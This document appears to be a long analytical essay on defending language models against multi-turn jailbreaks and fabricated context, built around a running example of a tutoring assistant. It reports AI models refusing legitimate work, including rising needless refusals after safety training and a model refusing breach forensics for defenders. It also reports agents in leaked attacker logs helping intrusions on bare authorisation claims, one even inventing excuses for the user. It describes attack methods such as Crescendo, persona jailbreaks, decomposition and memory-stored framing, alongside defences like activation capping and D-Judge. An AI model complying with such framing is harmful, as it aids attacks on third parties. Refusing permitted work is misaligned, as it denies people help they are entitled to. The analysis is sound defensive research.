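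*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the same training data and reports the best safety results for its own. The data combines attacks generated with five techniques, including Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, with an equal number of harmless dialogues from UltraChat, a collection of AI-written conversations. The harmless dialogues match the attacks in form and length so that the model can't simply learn to distrust long conversations.

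Before each reply, the model writes two lines. The first describes what the user really wants and whether helping could cause real harm. The second commits to a decision, either to comply or to refuse. The researchers know in advance which training conversations are harmful, so a simple rule can set the reward:

reward = 1 if the final decision is correct and a reply follows it, otherwise 0

Without the second condition, a model could earn the reward by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing. Only the last turn counts toward the reward. When Ma and colleagues spread the reward over every turn, the model became too ready to comply, since most turns in a gradual attack are harmless. *Not All Turns Matter* argues that training should identify which turns matter, because otherwise a model may miss risk that builds up midway through a conversation. Spreading one reward over every turn doesn't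 identify those turns, so the two findings are compatible.

The table shows results for two models with 8 billion parameters. "Instructions only" means that the untrained model was told to write the two lines.

| Measure | Llama 3.1: original | Llama 3.1: instructions only | Llama 3.1: trained | Qwen3: original | Qwen3: instructions only | Qwen3: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five attack sets | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |
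| Safe replies, human-written attacks | 38.0% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 75.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30.0% | 33.8% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 37.9% | 56.8% |

The human-written attacks, 537 conversations from 2024, remained the hardest to resist. The trained Llama still gave an unsafe reply in about four in ten of them. All the attacks were scripts written in advance. An attacker who could react to the trained model's replies would probably do better, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

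Needless refusals roughly doubled on Llama and more than tripled on Qwen3. XSTest and XSB consist of requests chosen to provoke needless refusals, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but most of those refusals would affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. One possible cause is that the researchers matched the harmless dialogues to the attacks in form and length but not in subject, so a model could get much of its reward by refusing anything near a dangerous topic. X-Boundary, the strongest competitor on Llama, has a similar trade-off. It averaged 86.3 per cent safe replies and refused 50.3 per cent of the harmless XSB requests.

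For the tutoring assistant, the most useful training examples would be pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, a student asks for the canal essay before the deadline, and in the other, a lecturer asks for it afterwards. A model could get both right only by using the date and the identity of the person asking.

### The Assistant Axis

Another approach starts from the idea that a long conversation can draw a model out of character. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues described a way to measure this shift in three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

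They chose 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and instructed each model to play every one. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five versions of the instruction, giving 1,200 replies. A judge model discarded replies in which the role did not come through. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, did the same for replies in the model's normal manner, and subtracted:

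v = mean(normal replies) − mean(all roles)

The direction v is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how closely the model keeps to its usual persona. The axis also closely matches the main way the roles differ, which suggests it isn't just a product of the subtraction.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models being tested drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the usual range, but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to cause drift, while requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the usual persona in place.

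The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Drift did not sustain itself. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a criminal information broker, then returned to its usual range after answering several ordinary requests for explanations. Before those requests, it had consistently answered harmful questions; afterwards, it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

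The researchers gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the usual Assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the usual persona, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

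To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position, τ, and corrected the activations h whenever they fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 2. If a reply's position is 1.4, the formula adds 0.6 in the direction of v to bring it to 2. If the position is 3, nothing changes. The researchers applied this correction, which they call activation capping, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

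Capping reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, or by roughly 50 per cent according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few rose slightly. The researchers picked the best of many settings, so the figures may be a little optimistic. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, so many would still succeed after a 60 per cent reduction.

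The jailbreaks in that test openly told the model to play a character who would comply. A scholarly frame may not require the model to change character. The tutoring student asks for a study plan, a checklist and essays in a set format, mostly the kinds of request that keep a model in its usual persona. In Llama, "tutor" and "reviewer" were among the five roles nearest the Assistant end. If the tutor's position never falls below the minimum, capping does nothing, and the assistant can write the canal essay in character.

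### Drift after compaction

When a session grows too long for the model's context, software can compact it by replacing older messages with a summary. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *CONTEXTECHO* that compaction doesn't reliably undo drift, even though it removes much of the earlier wording.

The researchers collected 57 long sessions with AI agents, mostly for programming. At various points they copied the session and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer kept to the usual assistant manner. The drift gap was the score after an equal amount of meaningless filler minus the score in the session. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the 0.08 margin the researchers set in advance as too small to matter.

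Drift did not build up steadily either. In one session, the gap was clear at the first step for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and appeared by step 25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Passages from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history, so the cause seems to be the type of material rather than the course of a particular session. Newer models vary widely. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

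These results need not conflict with the finding that coding keeps models near their usual persona, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues examined activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues scored its tone when it answered personal questions afterwards. When Ding and colleagues pushed one model's activations back towards the Assistant end, its tone score did not recover. The tone scores also depend heavily on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, five judges produced average gaps ranging from −0.116 to +0.166, so they disagreed on the gap's direction.

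A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual tone in nearly all the models. But the reminder included an explicit statement that the model had no preferences, which largely answers a question about its favourite language. For strict formatting rules, an unrelated exchange of the same shape worked just as well, so the reminder seems to act partly as a general reset.

Ding and colleagues measured tone and expressed preferences, not harmful replies. Compaction could create a different problem for the tutoring assistant. A summary might preserve the frame by recording that three sample essays are finished and one remains, but leave out the best evidence against it, which is the submission date in the syllabus.

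### Restating the request

Before replying to "The fourth one, in the same format", the tutoring assistant could rewrite it as a request that makes sense on its own: "Write a complete essay on why Britain's canals lost their traffic to the railways, for a question due this term." It could then consider how the reply might be used outside the conversation. Somebody could hand in the essay for marks, however it was described in earlier turns. The assistant would have a reason to find out who was asking, or to offer comments on a draft instead.

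Ma and colleagues' two lines come close to this procedure, although the first asks for the user's intent and the possible harm rather than a plain restatement. Instructing the models to write both lines raised the average share of safe replies by 6 points on Llama and 26 on Qwen3, much less than training did. When the researchers trained a model without the decision line, safety fell on every test, and on human-written attacks the model was less safe than the original. Removing the intent line did much less damage. Describing the request therefore seems to help little unless the model then commits to an answer.

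They also replaced the model's two lines with fixed ones, using 104 final requests from attacks. When the fixed lines contained a decision to refuse, even the untrained models replied safely every time. The untrained models' safety fell sharply with a decision to comply, but the trained models remained much safer. Training had evidently changed the replies as well as the decisions.

A model's restatement of a request can repeat the conversation's frame because the model writes it after reading the conversation. The tutor might write, "The user wants the last of four teaching samples", which fits everything in the chat but misses the problem. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) found that instructing a model to analyse intent worked poorly against complex jailbreaks, because the context could override that instruction too. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) instead trains models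 to analyse intent, using example analyses written by GPT-4.1. For the harmful examples, GPT-4.1 already had the forbidden request behind the disguise, which a deployed model would have to work out.

Sound reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe reply either. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) examined 450 conversations of 15 turns with three small reasoning models. In some turns the written reasoning was safe but the reply was not, especially in the Qwen model. Husieva and Alvarez suspected a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing it, based on activations.

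Backtranslation reduces the frame's influence by working from the reply. A model guesses what request could have produced the reply, and the system checks whether the protected model would refuse that request. For the canal essay, the guess might be "Write an essay on the decline of Britain's canals". Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, tested backtranslation on GPT-4o with five multi-turn attacks. It lowered the average success rate from 58.3 to 44.6 per cent, and Crescendo's from 81.8 to 61.2 per cent. The reduction is useful, but most Crescendo attacks still succeeded. In the tutoring case, backtranslation would also block the lecturer, because the sample essay would lead to the same guess.

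### Misleading the attacker's judge

Automated attacks often depend on a second model, the judge, to measure progress. The attacker sends a message, the judge scores how close the reply comes to the forbidden goal, and the attacker revises the message until the score beats the previous best. Gong and colleagues propose a defence, D-Judge, that interferes with those scores. A small model rewords each reply so that it looks more harmful than it is, and a separate check rejects any version that changes the meaning.

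Suppose a program is trying to get the canal essay from the tutor, and the tutor offers a hint about freight prices. D-Judge might phrase the hint like a passage from a finished essay. The judge then gives it a high score, and the program either builds on a message that achieved nothing or stops because it appears to have succeeded.

D-Judge reduced the average success rate of the five attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3 to 8.6 per cent. The best guard model in the comparison reduced it only to 40.4 per cent. Gong and colleagues scored the original replies, before rewording, so D-Judge couldn't lower the figure by disguising a real success. It was less effective when the attacker used a newer judge or kept going after a top score, as these results for X-Teaming show:

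| Attacker's set-up | No defence | With D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge, five-point scale | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| The same, but continuing after a top score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, four-point scale | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge, four-point scale | 59.8% | 25.3% |

Honest users receive reworded replies too. On a test of conversation quality, GPT-4's score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, though an AI judge gave those scores and D-Judge's rewording may have misled it as well. Performance on following instructions hardly changed. Each attempt at rewording takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, and ordinary conversations need 1.5 attempts on average, so a 500-token reply would take about four seconds longer.

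D-Judge should help much less against a patient person, who can judge progress by what a reply means. The rewording is designed to preserve that meaning, so a student would recognise a hint however it was phrased. Gong and colleagues also say the defence is unlikely to work against attackers who prepare their messages on another model and need no feedback from the protected one. The course packet is one such case. If the tutor responds with the whole canal essay, D-Judge will reword it and deliver it.

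## Telling genuine context from manufactured context

A tutoring assistant can receive identical course packets from a lecturer who wants a fourth sample essay after the deadline and a student who wants one before it, so it can't tell them apart by the packet alone. A company could have its model ignore everything users write about themselves and their purposes, but many honest users would then get worse answers.

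### Honest reasons for giving context

Context can properly change the answer to a question. A nurse who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous may need exact thresholds to check a prescription, while an anxious stranger with the same question may need the number of a poison centre. A novelist writing a poisoning needs a scene that readers believe, which seldom depends on a precise dose. Security staff ask about attacks because their job is to stop them.

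Context can also call for more caution. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope (OpenAI, 2025). Naming a hardware shop would be a reasonable answer to the question alone, but given the job loss and the rent, OpenAI wants the model to respond to a possible risk of suicide.

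Refusing people who have good reasons can do damage. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company's main cloud language model refused to analyse the forensic data. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, calls this kind of obstacle for defenders a "safety penalty".

A manufactured frame copies the signals that honest users give, and the model usually has no way to check them. A signal is weaker evidence the more often dishonest people send it. Suppose a tenth of the people who ask the tutoring assistant for a complete essay are lecturers and the rest are students. If 80 per cent of the lecturers mention their job and 2 per cent of the students pretend to have it, about 82 per cent of the people who claim to be lecturers are telling the truth. If students learn that the claim works and 40 per cent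 of them start making it, the same claim is true only 18 per cent of the time.

A full course packet used to be better evidence than a one-line claim because it took hours to forge, but a language model can now write such a packet in minutes.

### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate monitor makes mostly false accusations when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is hostile, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of hostile conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. In a million conversations, 100 are hostile and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent ones:

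share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Hostile conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is also optimistic for a conversation-level monitor. Zscaler measured a rate of 2.8 per cent for its detector, which caught 92.1 per cent of attacks. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were hostile, only about 1 in 300 of that detector's flags would be correct.

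If the company refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 11 innocent people for each attacker it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a flagged conversation is hostile, H the harm done by helping an attacker, and C the cost of refusing an honest user. Refusing is better than answering when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With p at about 8 per cent, H must be more than 11 times C. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but the canal essay probably doesn't, because a lecturer who needs a sample loses about as much time as a student would save by cheating.

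Escalating to human review avoids most wrongful refusals, but at five minutes per conversation, reviewers would need about 91 hours to check the 1,090 flags, and more than nine in ten of the people whose conversations they read would be innocent. A second automatic check would take less of reviewers' time. If it also caught 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent conversations it received, it would leave 81 attacks and about 10 innocent conversations, so roughly 89 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but two classifiers given the same manufactured frame may well make the same mistake. The second check is therefore more useful if it draws on something outside the conversation, such as the account's history.

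When a suspicion is mistaken, a partial answer does less harm than a refusal. The tutor could comment on a draft, which would help an honest student without giving a dishonest one what they wanted. The lecturer would still not get the sample. Decomposition attacks work by combining partial answers, so answering in part is safer when the withheld part is hard to reconstruct from the rest.

### What attackers wrote in practice

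Most evidence about jailbreaks comes from researchers attacking models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, instead analyzes logs that criminals and other users accidentally left exposed on the internet. The logs include prompts, instruction files and tool output from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

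Claiming to own the target was among the most common methods. Users also described their work as a hacking competition or a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Some split risky work across sessions and files. In one toolkit, Hephaestus, more than a dozen AI agents each had neutrally worded instructions for a narrow part of an intrusion, and none had the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

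Several of these cases developed over a conversation. One user said he was testing the defences of his own home network and asked for software to flood it with traffic. The model asked some questions, accepted his answers and wrote the basic tools. It began to object only after he had the software, when his requests revealed a network of nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

In another case, the model supplied part of the frame itself. A user wanted to message tens of millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up with the sender. When the user replied that they were former members of his own site, the model completely reversed its judgement. It also suggested that the names of other companies on the address lists were only internal labels, an excuse the user had not offered. Talos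 found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the same site had collected people's contacts without their consent.

A third user stored his claim of authorisation in the assistant's persistent memory, so each new session started with the frame in place. A monitor that reads only the new messages would miss the claim.

The models did not accept every claim. Some required a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement setting out what the user could test. In other sessions, repeating the words "bug bounty" was enough. When one model refused to help attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, the user switched to a model without safety training, so the refusal only delayed the work.

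Even Talos often could not tell whether a user had a real client or had invented one to persuade the model. One workspace appeared to belong to a legitimate researcher. It listed the systems the user could test, those that were off limits and the payment for each type of flaw. Another user seemed to do some genuine consulting but also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target. In *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who do this work for a living.

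*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a similar imbalance. In more than 1,000 attacker sessions, Codex, running GPT-5.2, produced one policy-violation notice and Claude Opus 4.5 produced nine. The investigators received several such notices from Claude while building a tool to analyse the logs. Newer models have since replaced both, and the count may leave out refusals that the models wrote as ordinary replies.

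### How common is elaborate framing?

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) also found little sign of sophistication in a much larger study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They assembled 2.2 million conversations from six public collections and analysed a sample of 103,981. They compared successful jailbreaks, failed attempts and normal conversations on 12 measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses.

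Their measure of difference, Cliff's delta, compares randomly chosen messages a and b from two groups:

δ = P(a scores higher than b) − P(b scores higher than a)

A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that one group always does. Across 36 comparisons, the average was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20. If there were no ties, one group's message was longer in about 60 per cent of pairs. A filter for unusually complex messages would therefore catch few of these attempts without flagging many ordinary users.

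Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex ordinary people's jailbreaks get, perhaps because of the limits of human language and thought. In one of the collections, the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, while the assistants' replies became less toxic in June 2023. The researchers attribute this drop in toxicity to model updates.

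The study is a poor guide to gradual framing because the researchers identified jailbreaks by toxic language. Software scored each conversation, which counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's text passed the toxicity threshold, a failed one if only the user's did, and normal otherwise. The five polite messages that lead to the canal essay would therefore count as normal, as would most Crescendo conversations, unless the user became openly abusive. A novelist's work with the model on a scene full of slurs could count as a jailbreak. The researchers defined jailbreaks by outcome because intent is hard to measure, but toxic wording is a narrow definition of a harmful outcome.

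For the same reason, the study doesn't provide the base rate needed for a monitor. About 5 per cent of its conversations counted as jailbreaks or attempts, far more than 1 in 10,000, but two of its six collections came from events at the DEF CON hacking conference, and toxic language is not the same as hostility.

Talos' sample has the opposite weakness. It includes polite and businesslike attackers, but only those careless enough to expose their logs, and people who plan an elaborate frame may also be better at hiding their logs. The report describes about ten operations in detail. Even in a random sample of that size, a method that one attacker in ten used would not appear about 35 per cent of the time.

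The two sources make it likely that simple attempts are much more common than carefully built frames, though neither measures how rare the careful ones are. They also suggest that this is because an attacker who can get help by claiming to own a server doesn't need five turns of preparation. If companies make such claims less effective, some attackers will presumably work harder to support them. The human limits that Creo and colleagues propose would not restrain an attacker who uses a language model to write the messages. Creo and colleagues also worry that ordinary users could copy more sophisticated attacks that researchers publish.

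### Three policies on stated purpose

A company can judge a request by the harm the output could do whatever the stated purpose, give weight to plausible context, or require proof of who is asking. For the course packet, the policies lead to different results:

| Policy | Lecturer, after the deadline | Student, before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the output | No essay | No essay |
| Give weight to plausible context | Essay | Essay |
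| Require verified access | Essay | No essay |

#### Judging by the output

Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, models should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could seriously harm people, even for historical or educational purposes. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions. The same rules apply to content in code or another language.

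A frame can't change what a set of instructions enables somebody to do. OpenAI rules out political persuasion tailored to a particular person, even when users ask to have their own views changed, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

As an exception, the Spec lets a model translate, summarise or reformat restricted material that the user has provided, since the user already has it. But the model must not create or infer the missing parts. Under that rule, a model could reformat the existing exhibits of a dangerous packet but could not fill in the blank one.

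This approach burdens people with good reasons, such as Hugging Face's staff during the breach. Anthropic accepts a similar drawback with the "safety margin" around its classifiers. The approach also does little when the output itself is harmless, as with the canal essay. Spam and scams raise the same problem, and OpenAI handles them mainly through system-level measures because the harm comes from how people use the text.

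#### Giving weight to context

For less dangerous material, OpenAI gives context much more weight. The 2025 Spec allows gore in scientific, historical or artistic work. Stated intent can also count against a user. A model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but not for someone who says they want to buy enough explosives to build it. When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intent and comply.

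Base rates favour believing users when the possible harm is modest. If only 1 user in 10,000 is hostile, believing everyone is correct for the other 9,999. The Talos logs are the best argument against doing this for riskier work, because the models in those logs believed people whose claims had no support.

The same Spec tells models never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A dishonest user can give the right answer, so the question mostly inconveniences honest ones. That rule concerns illegal activity, so a university could still have its tutor ask whether an essay is for submission, but the answer would reveal little if students knew which one would get them the essay. Some models asked Talos' bug hunters for a link to a public programme. This is more useful because a model with web access can check whether the programme exists and covers the target, though not whether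 the user will stay within its limits.

OpenAI also says its models should not let less authoritative text, including their own earlier messages, affect how they interpret more authoritative principles. In the tutor example, three finished sample essays could set the format of the next reply but could not change what counts as coursework. This rule addresses gradual framing quite precisely, but it describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Spec that its production models do not fully follow the document.

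The current Model Spec, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people want.

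In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most basic prohibitions unchanged. He summarises the new guidance as telling the model to use context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. This would help with "the fourth one, in the same format" if the model treated this term's submission date as one of those details. But Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases, and telling a lecturer from a student with an identical packet is a very hard case.

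Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with its Anthropic equivalent, Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue. A model with good character may handle a case that no rule anticipated, such as a nurse with an unusual patient. Fixed rules give an attacker less to argue with, and outsiders can more easily check whether a model followed them. The Spec now asks for more judgement too, so the two documents differ in degree.

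#### Requiring verified access

Verification uses evidence from outside the conversation, which the other two policies lack. A university could connect its tutoring assistant to the login system and the list of deadlines. The assistant could then confirm that a lecturer was asking and that the deadline had passed, and no packet could change either fact. For security work, a company could confirm a customer's employer and agree in advance which systems the customer may test.

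Verification helps by lowering the share of attackers among the users who pass. If half of honest users can pass a check but only 1 attacker in 100 can, the ratio of attackers to honest users is about 50 times lower in the verified group than among all users. The company can then give verified users fuller answers while keeping stricter rules for everyone else.

But half of the honest users in this example can't pass the check, and they are unlikely to be a random half. Independent researchers, students and self-taught security testers often have no institution to vouch for them, and a novelist has no licence to show. Users also have to hand over identity documents or details of their work, which the company then has to protect.

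The person using a verified account may also not be its verified owner. According to Axios, some of the hackers in Talos' logs appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts and access keys. An attacker who steals such an account also gets the trust its owner has earned. Even the real owner may have more than one purpose, like the consultant who tried passwords on a server outside the job. AI companies therefore still need to monitor verified users, although they can respond to a flag by calling the user's employer instead of refusing the request.
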